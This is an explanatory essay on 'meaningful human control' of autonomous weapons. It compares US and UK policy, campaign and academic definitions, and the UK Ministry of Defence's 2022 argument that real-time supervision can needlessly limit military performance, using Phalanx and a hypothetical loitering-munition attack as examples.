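# Meaningful human control of weapons and the argument that real-time supervision limits military performance

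## Weapons that select their own targets, and where people control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by its operator. The UK Ministry of Defence argued in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) that people can control AI-enabled weapons without always supervising them in real time, and that requiring such supervision may needlessly limit military performance. Others hold that a person must judge each use of lethal force. They often call this "meaningful human control", a phrase with several rival definitions. Human Rights Watch (2025), a co-founder of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, has long called for meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states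 must act now to preserve it.

### The steps of an engagement

In an attack on a tank, a sensor such as a radar or a drone's camera first detects an object on a road. An analyst or software identifies it as a tank rather than a tractor, and as an enemy tank. This tank is then selected as the target from everything the sensor has found. The next step is the decision to attack it now, with this weapon, in these surroundings. The weapon fires. Afterwards a person or the weapon's software assesses the damage, and either stops the attack or fires again.

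A person can act at every step. A drone operator can point the camera, check the image against other intelligence, choose the tank, and then hold fire because a bus has pulled up beside it. With some munitions, the operator can still call off the attack after launch. The operator can also leave most of these steps to a machine, and soldiers have long done so without anyone calling the result autonomous. A homing missile, for example, steers itself, but to a target that a person has chosen.

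The U.S. Department of Defense bases its definitions on that choice. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The software may still find and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. The operator may also select a particular group of targets, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single object. But a weapon instructed to attack any tank of a given model is selecting its own targets.

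### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses shorter terms. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each engagement, on the loop if a person can only veto engagements, and out of the loop if a person can do neither. The American directive does not use these phrases, but its categories roughly match them. Semi-autonomous weapons keep a human in the loop. "Operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, keep a human on the loop. Other autonomous weapons leave humans out of the loop.

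American policy bans none of these weapons outright, but senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, a common misconception that Michael Horowitz set out to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

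The loop labels are rough. They describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself, since a crew may be able to switch the same gun from one mode to another. They also leave out how long a person has to intervene, so someone with two seconds to veto a shot and someone with ten minutes are both "on the loop". The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) has a finer scale with five steps: human operated, operator assistance, task autonomy, "conditional autonomy", where an operator chooses an action and supervises it under specified conditions, and "highly autonomous", where systems make independent decisions within goals set by people. The extra terms have not made discussion much more precise. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, published when an update of the American directive was pending, people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous",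 "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

### Four points of control

People can shape what a weapon that selects its own targets does when they design it, test it, choose to send it and set its limits. The term "out of the loop" can obscure this by suggesting that nobody controls the weapon at all.

Control begins with design and testing. Engineers decide what the weapon can recognise, what it does when an identification is uncertain, and whether it has an abort function for operators to use later. The American directive calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

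Next, a commander gives the order to deploy, having decided to use this weapon at this place and time rather than use a different one or not attack. The order also sets the weapon's parameters: the types of target it may attack, the area, how long it may operate and how many engagements it may carry out. People exercise this control by parameters before the weapon is used. Under the American directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

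Real-time supervision is the only one of the four that takes place during the engagement. A person watches the weapon as it operates and can approve, stop or redirect an attack.

UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, divides the list differently. It counted three forms of control that had become widely accepted: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and interaction between person and machine during use. Listing the environment separately is useful because, besides restricting what a weapon may attack, a force can restrict where it goes, for example by keeping it to an area that civilians have left.

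The people at these points know different things. An engineer may know the weapon thoroughly but know nothing about the village where someone will use it five years later. A commander knows the village as the last reconnaissance showed it. A supervisor with a working video link has the advantage of seeing what is happening there now, such as a bus pulling up. But supervision takes time and attention, and it depends on a link that an enemy may jam.

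Diplomats have debated the same tradeoff. The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE) works by consensus and meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At a 2025 consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise control beforehand in certain systems or situations.

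### A ship's gun and a munition that searches

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun, is a warship's last layer of defence against missiles. The US Navy tried it at sea in 1977 and first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) says that the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles and fast aircraft, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. An older text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, says that Phalanx also performs the cease-fire step itself, so it can run the whole sequence from search to the end of firing. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

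British ships also carry Phalanx guns. Tom Watts reported in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, that Royal Navy and Royal Fleet Auxiliary vessels share a pool of them in rotation. He wrote that in automatic mode Phalanx can engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, and it can reportedly track six targets at once.

The crew therefore controls the gun mainly by choosing its mode. The Block 1B version, which first went to sea in 1999, gives them a larger role. According to *Last line of defense*, published by its manufacturer, RTX, it has control stations where operators can track a target and identify it by sight before the gun engages. Block 1B can also fire at helicopters, drones and small fast boats, and a small boat is much easier to mistake for harmless traffic than an incoming missile is.

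A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area until a target appears. Israel Aerospace Industries developed an early one, the Harpy, in the 1980s to find and attack enemy radars. Phalanx stays on its ship and shoots at things that come close, mostly at sea and at great speed, whereas a loitering munition flies out to search and may encounter whatever is in the area. The longer it flies and the wider its search area, the less the person who launched it can know about what it will find.

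iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, made a similar point with two imaginary systems, both of which select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions. The other also strikes back at the place they came from. For the interceptor, iPRAW thought, good design and continued supervision after activation could amount to meaningful human control. The counterattack would need someone to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement before any force was used. It is worth noticing that iPRAW kept supervision even in the easy case.

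American policy makes a related allowance for defence. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from the special senior review if they protect bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and if they select only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people).

Outsiders find it hard to establish what a loitering munition does in practice. The makers of the Switchblade 300, a 2.5-kilogram model that British forces have ordered, state that an operator must approve each strike and can call it off if, for example, a civilian walks into view. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this. Watts, who has catalogued such systems from open sources, concluded that researchers generally cannot tell whether a particular system is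 autonomous, because they cannot verify what the operator did.

Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, contrasted the broad American and ICRC definitions of autonomous weapons, which are based on selecting and engaging targets, with an older British one that required a machine able to understand "higher-level intent". Phalanx in automatic mode meets the broad definition but not the British one, and the ministry's doctrine called it "automated". The ministry has since withdrawn that doctrine, and the government, in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, declined to adopt an official replacement. Without an official definition, a British assurance that the country has no "fully autonomous" weapons is hard to test.

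### The rules for an attack, and the review of a weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack regardless of the weapon used. The three IHL rules that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

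These rules apply to different steps of the engagement. Distinction depends heavily on identifying and selecting targets, where good sensors and software may help a great deal. Proportionality is part of the decision to attack, and whether an attack on the same tank is proportionate can change from one minute to the next.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive requires a preliminary legal review of autonomous weapons before formal development and a full one before fielding.

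In a weapons review, lawyers examine a weapon and the ways a force expects to use it, but they do not approve individual attacks. A soldier can still commit a crime with a rifle that passed review. Autonomous weapons are harder to review because the choice of target, which a rifle leaves to the soldier, depends partly on the weapon's design. Reviewers have to judge in advance how the weapon will choose targets in places they have not seen.

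### Software that recommends targets

Armed forces also use software that sorts sensor data, flags likely targets and passes recommendations to people, who decide whether to attack. This software doesn't fire anything and is not an autonomous weapon. Under the American definitions, a weapon whose software cues targets to an operator is semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which ones to engage.

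The argument over human control still covers this software, for a reason found in an early statement of the idea. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to the CCW, started from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target, without clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise substantive control. If an officer approves every recommendation after a glance, there is formally a human in the loop, but the software has in effect selected the targets.

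The Ministry of Defence recognised part of this problem in 2022. It warned of a "responsibility gap" between commanders and systems that make decisions or recommendations, and accepted that software which filters information for decision-makers can complicate human control. But when software only makes a recommendation, a person still decides whether to fire, often with time to check it first. A crew that has set Phalanx to automatic has given up most of that time.

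The legal line between them may also be moving. In September 2026 the GGE characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari pointed out that sensors and analytical software in a network could fit that wording merely because they can supply information for an engagement. States might then have to review them as weapons, although Sari found it unclear whether the GGE had intended that.

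## What "meaningful human control" means

In November 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 addressed a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, to delegates to the CCW. It asked them to consider a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, without any other information. There is a human in the loop, because each shot needs that person's action, but a simple electrical switch could do the job equally well. The group wanted states to work out what a person must know and do for human control to be "meaningful".

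### A reply to British policy

Article 36 had coined the phrase that April while criticising the British government. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human. According to the note, this would be legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out the tension and called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

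The group named three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

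People have disagreed about whether setting a weapon's parameters is enough for meaningful human control for about as long as the phrase has existed. Article 36 thought it was not enough. Nobody expected even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without some parameters, so a test requiring only parameters would exclude nothing. The British government put more weight on parameters. In June 2013 a minister told the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could operate automatically, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013).

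### Why "over individual attacks"

People often use the phrase without saying what humans should control. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) noted that this had already led to different readings, such as control over weapon systems in general or over functions like selecting and attacking targets. The NGO Article 36 focused on control over individual attacks because the rules of international humanitarian law apply to each attack. The duty to take precautions, for example, falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

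In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), the group Article 36 argued that only people can apply the legal rules governing attacks. A munition that homes in on the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine is carrying out a process, not applying the rule of distinction, and a commander must foresee the results of that process to judge whether the attack is lawful. The group concluded that a person must make this judgement about a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time, and must be able to act on it.

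An attack may still involve many shots at many objects, so it is not obvious where one attack ends and another begins. If a commander sends a weapon against a group of armoured vehicles in a small area that the commander knows well, it seems reasonable to treat this as one attack. If the vehicles are scattered over a whole district, the commander knows much less about what surrounds each of them, and a single legal judgement can hardly cover them all. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the idea of an attack until commanders were approving whole operations at once. An operation could then look acceptable overall while including unlawful strikes. Existing law does not specify where the limit lies, and the group admitted that its own proposal did not either.

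Roff and Moyes took a stricter position, arguing that a weapon may not go on from one attack to another unless a human orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack. That judgement belongs at the tactical level, where people deal with particular targets, and an order from someone running the wider campaign cannot replace it.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, asks whether the individual attack is the right unit for assessing control. It describes a squad entering a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in a room is a civilian. All of these decisions matter, and the paper leaves open which of them meaningful human control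 should govern.

### What people must know, and whether they must be able to stop the attack

By 2016 Article 36 had expanded its original requirements into four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds in expected ways, it fails without causing outcomes that people should avoid, and its users can understand how it works.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
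- A person makes a timely judgement and acts on it, and there is potential for timely intervention.
- There is a framework of accountability, which covers the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

In any given environment, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and people have less control over it. Unexpected civilians may arrive, or the commander's aims may change. The environment also matters, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

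These elements do not rule out every weapon that chooses its own target. In a 2013 memorandum, Article 36 discussed sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell. A commander picks an area shortly before firing, and the munition's sensors then search it for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a vehicle engine. A tractor or a school bus could also match. After launch, the commander cannot control what the munition hits. Even so, Article 36 thought that a commander could know what was at risk if the area was small and fixed and the search was short. It was more worried that better sensors would be used to justify larger areas and longer searches.

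The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign on the subject, proposed a stricter standard in May 2014 that effectively requires real-time supervision. Whoever commands or operates the weapon must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and must notice and respond to anything that has changed since the attack was planned. There must be enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

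Horowitz and Scharre objected that hardly any weapon in history would meet such a standard. Soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and no one can call back a thrown stone. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. Few people would say that this pilot lacks control. They argued that a definition that excludes such ordinary cases cannot explain what is new about autonomous weapons.

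They therefore began with weapons already in use and looked for what human control over them had in common. They arrived at three components:

- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

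This definition does not require that a weapon be recallable after launch. It also relies mostly on existing law, because it treats the operator's information as sufficient if it is enough to judge that the attack is lawful. This makes the definition easier for armed forces to accept, but it offers little to someone who thinks existing law is too weak.

The comparison with older weapons has limits as well. A stone or an artillery shell cannot be recalled, but it lands soon after someone has aimed it at a chosen place. When a munition searches for half an hour, the situation has much more time to change, and the person who launched it may not know which object it will strike. Horowitz and Scharre are right that control has never required perfect knowledge, but this does not show that knowledge at the moment of launch is enough for such a weapon.

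### Control by many people

People other than the one who launches a weapon also influence what it does, so Roff and Moyes divided human control into three layers: before, during and after the use of force.

Before a conflict, people exercise control through design, development, purchasing and training. They can build a weapon to degrade safely when something breaks and issue guidance on where it may operate. During a conflict, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted harm. Afterwards, someone must answer for the result. One proposal is that the law could treat autonomous weapons as tools and hold commanders responsible through existing concepts such as recklessness or dereliction of duty. Roff compared such weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers, whose handlers could be held to account for failing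 to train and care for them properly.

Roff and Moyes also took a broad view of intervention. They thought there should be some way to intervene in time, but that another system or process could do it instead of a human. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the possible harm. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Roff wrote that meaningful human control meant the processes and rules people create to manage the use of weapons, and had never meant direct physical control over them. She wrote that people who insisted on a human pulling every trigger had misunderstood it.

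Merel Ekelhof reached a similar view by looking at military practice in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Modern armed forces spread control across a targeting process in which different people set objectives, study possible targets, choose weapons, plan the mission, carry it out and assess the results. Someone who looks for human control only in the last moments before a strike will miss most of it. For example, when a pilot is sent to bomb a fixed target, commanders, lawyers and staff officers may have chosen and approved the target, and the pilot may know only what the aircraft's sensors show. If meaningful human control required one person to hold all the information and make all the decisions, many ordinary air strikes would lack it.

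Mark Roorda, a Dutch military lawyer, has argued that a good targeting process can be enough for an autonomous weapon. In his view, commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures properly will use such weapons only where the weapons can act as intended, and commanders who use them elsewhere are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agreed that a controller need not be close to the attack in space or time, but doubted that current procedures would give commanders the understanding they need. A general can have an official duty to consider the relevant factors without being able to do so. Before sending out an autonomous drone, the general would have to consider its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with IHL in that particular place, whether the staff could shut it down immediately, whether an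 enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators had been trained.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers of technology at Delft, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza argued that for a person to be morally responsible for an action, the process behind the decision must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and still be unable to do it, so the process is not responding to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to a weapon together with the people who design and use it.

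The "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. A sensor that reports whether children are present at a target tracks that fact only if it would report children when they were there and not when they were absent. One correct report doesn't show that it meets this condition. Software trained to tell wolves from huskies once gave good results because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It was tracking snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

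A weapon also has to act on what it detects in a way that fits people's reasons. If the presence of children is a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire when children appear. The relevant reasons may belong to a designer or a lawmaker rather than the operator, so people have to settle whose reasons count before they can say whether a weapon is under control.

The "tracing" condition concerns responsibility. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. It is not enough for one person to meet the first requirement and another to meet the second. For example, if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the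 weapon, then the weapon is not under meaningful human control, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

On this account, a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the responsibility is clear. The account's authors accepted this odd consequence. Control in this sense makes it possible to blame someone for a crime but does not prevent it.

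### Different rules for different weapons

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini thought it was a mistake to look for a single level of control that suits every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), argued that human control has three purposes: to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, to make sure that someone is accountable, and to keep decisions about life and death with a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on the weapon and its use. They adapted a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

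1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses one.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a human supervises and can abort the attack.
5. A program selects and engages targets within a mission defined at activation, with no further human involvement.

By default, a human would have to choose the target, as at the first two levels. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part would describe the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part would state the level of control. For example, if a system only defends against incoming rockets, as Israel's Iron Dome does, supervision with the power to abort might be enough. If people chose the target during planning, an operator might need only to confirm that nothing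 important has changed. Capabilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning and swarming, should always move the requirement towards the strictest levels.

This model has the advantage of giving a definite answer when states have agreed on nothing, because its default is that a human chooses the target. That default is strict enough to make many military powers unwilling to sign.

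Other proposals keep a general standard and break it into factors that a commander can check. *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook's paper for the US Air Force's Air University, recommended assessing time, geography and discernment. A commander can fix time and geography in advance, which brings this test close to control by parameters. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, by Jonathan Kwik (2022), sets out a framework with five main parts: awareness, "weaponeering" (matching the weapon and its settings to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The parts depend on one another. Awareness helps people choose a weapon and limit where it operates, and they can better predict what it will do if they understand it and have limited its surroundings.

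### One munition, 20 square kilometres, 30 minutes

An imaginary attack illustrates the differences. A commander launches a loitering munition to find and destroy enemy air-defence radars in an area of 20 square kilometres. An hour-old report places one lorry-mounted radar there. The area is mostly farmland but contains a village with a school. Nobody can contact the munition after launch. It compares radar signals with a stored list and dives on the first match. If it finds none within 30 minutes, it crashes without exploding.

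These limits are fairly tight, since the Harpy NG, a more recent version of the Israeli radar-hunter, can search for up to nine hours. But a square of 20 square kilometres is about 4.5 kilometres across, and a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour could cross it in less than seven minutes. The radar could be in an empty field at launch and next to the school when the munition arrives, and the munition would detect the same signal in both places.

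None of the definitions was written with this case in mind, so the verdicts below are interpretations.

| Definition | Is this launch under meaningful human control? | Is real-time supervision necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | No | Yes, for every attack |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | Yes, for weapons that search for their own targets, unless states agree on an exception |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, because of the village | Only where the weapon cannot otherwise respond to morally important changes |
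| Article 36 (2016) | Doubtful | Possibly, if the weapon operates for longer periods |
| Roff and Moyes | Doubtful | No, if something else can intervene in time |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the targeting process | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the commander knows enough to judge the attack lawful | No |

The more permissive definitions concentrate on what people knew and did before the launch. Horowitz and Scharre's definition requires enough information to judge the attack lawful, but not the ability to recall the munition. It is hard to say whether an hour-old report about a moving radar is enough. With a school in the area, a careful commander might decide that it is not, and the launch would then fail this test too. Under Ekelhof's view, an assessor would also consider the work of everyone else involved. If planners had drawn the area to exclude the village and the roads around it,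 they would have dealt with much of the danger in advance.

The 30 minutes matter more under Article 36's elements, because the group wrote that the ability to stop a weapon "may be necessary" if it operates for a longer period. It didn't say how long, but half an hour seems long when the target can cross the whole area in seven minutes. The commander's objective also matters. The reported radar is a specific military objective, but if the order is to destroy any radar that appears, the munition comes close to setting its own objective, which Article 36 rejected.

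Roff and Moyes would allow an automatic safeguard in place of a human supervisor. The munition could, for instance, break off its attack whenever the signal came from within a kilometre of the school. This would address the most obvious danger without a data link, but it would not protect a bus full of civilians on a country road, because nobody could have mapped the bus's position in advance.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the munition fails the tracking condition because it would attack even though the same bus gives people a strong reason to hold fire. It might pass in an empty desert, where that reason would never arise. They accept that people can also keep control by shaping a machine's surroundings, just as separate lanes could keep automated cars away from cyclists.

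Giving an operator a live video link and an abort switch changes very little for Horowitz and Scharre, who would have accepted a well-informed launch without either, but it removes most of Article 36's doubts. The operator can now respond to the bus, so the munition and operator together may satisfy the tracking condition if the operator is paying attention. ICRAC would still want to know whether the operator sees enough of the area and has time to think. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object because this is an attack, and they might accept a mere power to abort only for purely defensive systems. They would want a person to choose the radar, or at least to approve the strike on it.

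The verdicts change again if a drone with four missiles replaces the munition and flies from one radar to the next. A commander who knew the area well might still meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard with a single order. Roff and Moyes's rule would require a new order and a new legal judgement for each new attack, and it would be hard to call the whole flight one attack if the radars were kilometres apart.

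### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Two governments could both promise meaningful human control, yet one could launch the munition and the other refuse, each citing a serious definition. Critics have made this objection from early on. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that gave the impression of having solved the problem, and that putting it undefined into an international agreement could lead to bad policy. The month after their paper appeared, CNAS (2015) told delegates that its analysis of how people control weapons today did not settle whether the CCW should adopt the concept. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support a requirement of meaningful human control, called it "little more than an empty box".

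Article 36 replied that it had left the phrase open on purpose. "Meaningful" marked a threshold, and states were supposed to negotiate where it lay, as they would have to with any other adjective. This is a fair point against some of the critics, because the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the British one of "context-appropriate human involvement" are no more exact. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because it is general, whereas what is "appropriate" varies with the context.

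The openness also had a political purpose. Richard Moyes, who heads Article 36 and coined the phrase, privately called it a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table, according to his co-author Roff. It attracted interest from governments that would not support a ban. They could agree that humans should keep control without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was.

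UNIDIR also argued that an undefined term is not automatically useless as law, because treaties on the laws of war already contain terms they do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects". But besides prohibiting "unnecessary suffering" in general, states also banned particular weapons, including blinding lasers in a 1995 protocol to the CCW. The comparison therefore supports combining a general phrase with more specific rules, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed, more than it supports a treaty that contains only the phrase.

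An open phrase is also easier to defend at the start of a negotiation than after ten years of it. Roff wrote in 2024 that she had not seen the work on the concept produce much clarity, and that the standards for "meaningful" had become "sliding goal posts". In 2025 the GGE chair asked whether control beforehand can be enough, a question on which ICRAC had disagreed with Horowitz and Scharre a decade earlier.

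Aurel Sari suggested that the GGE's September 2026 characterisation of autonomous weapons might cover software elsewhere in a network. If it does, it is less clear what people have to control. The operator with the abort switch may be able to stop the munition but know nothing about the software that supplied its list of radar signals. Under the tracing condition, someone would have to understand how the munition and the software work together and accept responsibility for the result.

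## The Ministry of Defence's 2022 argument

The UK Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* on 15 June 2022 alongside its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Most of it concerns military AI in general, including back-office software. The argument about weapons takes up one page, and a short Annex C sets out British policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

The ministry's central rule is that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can supervise the weapon in real time, or people can control it by setting its operational parameters. The ministry did not rank these options, so it accepted control by parameters as a full alternative to supervision. The campaign group Article 36 had refused to accept this in 2013.

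The ministry wrote that people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous" control without real-time supervision, and that always requiring supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". In its example, a navy defending a ship against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, may need systems that detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react.

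The word "constraint" reflects the tone of the whole policy, in which the ministry promised to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. It compared AI to electricity. People planning a large electrical system start with what they want it to do, and engineers then deal with safety during design, manufacture and use. The ministry thought that limits set at the start might be arbitrary and soon out of date, and a rule requiring supervision everywhere would be a limit of this kind. The ministry conceded that the comparison was imperfect. Using AI, unlike using electricity, involves deciding how much judgement to hand over.

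### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can control a weapon that selects its own targets by setting its parameters before use.
2. Some threats arrive too fast for a person to react.
3. Against those threats, compulsory real-time supervision would make the weapon perform worse, and control does not depend on it because the parameters already provide control.
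4. Therefore, real-time supervision should not be compulsory for every weapon.

The conclusion is modest enough that a single example can support it, since one good exception defeats a rule that allows none. The example is strong because "operational performance" here means whether the ship's crew survive, and a rule would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds if its main effect were the loss of ships. The ministry's ethical principles for AI, in Annex A, also allow that there may be a strong ethical case for using an AI system that leads to a more ethical outcome.

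But the example supports some premises more than others. It shows that supervision can limit military performance, which helps to explain why the ministry called a universal requirement "inappropriate". Whether supervision is also "unnecessary" depends on the first premise, and the speed of a missile has no bearing on that. A requirement can slow a force down and still be necessary. Verifying a target before firing slows soldiers down, for example, but few people would drop the duty for that reason. The first premise is still plausible for a ship's gun, because very little besides a weapon approaches a ship at such speed and the engagement is over quickly, but the ministry did not give these reasons.

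The example also fails to distinguish between approving each shot and supervising the weapon as it fires. A person who cannot approve each shot may still be able to watch the gun and switch it off, for instance if a friendly aircraft appears. According to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2013), Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, had this arrangement in mind when he told the House of Lords in March 2013 that he saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, "even if it has a manual override". The American directive calls such weapons operator-supervised. The example therefore shows that requiring a person to approve every shot is unworkable, but it is less clear that it rules out requiring someone to watch the weapon and be able to stop it. An override is probably useless against a single hypersonic missile, but it might help during an attack that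 lasts several minutes.

### What the ministry ruled out

In Annex C, the UK Ministry of Defence still opposed creating or using systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". It wrote that using such weapons could not satisfy either the fundamental principles of IHL or Britain's own values. It also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

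The ministry denied that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable". Its default approach was human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share the work. It expected teaming to be the most effective arrangement overall and to make problems easier to deal with. The ministry argued that military results typically depend on speed and accuracy, and that a force can achieve a great deal of both without giving AI "problematic levels of discretion or judgement". It added that some weapon concepts might prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly.

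The ethical principles also describe the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes as essential. Under them, the duty holder, the person formally responsible for the risks, should accept responsibility for a system only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to those risks.

Which weapons this rules out depends almost entirely on the meaning of "context-appropriate". "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", and every weapon has some human involvement in its lifecycle, if only because people designed and bought it. Campaigners had raised a related worry in November 2020, when Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* warned that the British view of human control might focus disproportionately on the early stages of research and development.

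The promise about "fully autonomous" weapons has the same problem. Annex C does not define the term, but the surrounding sentences suggest it means weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. On that reading, a munition that searches for its own target and cannot be recalled is not fully autonomous if the ministry considers its parameters appropriate.

### British wording from 2013 to 2022

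Ministers had been using the ship as their example for nine years. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the Lords that a few naval defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, with naval personnel setting the parameters. He compared an automatic system to a car's automatic gearbox, which responds to a few inputs in the same way each time. He said a fully autonomous system would make high-level decisions in complex surroundings, and people might not be able to predict the results in detail. But he said weapons would "always—always—be under human control".

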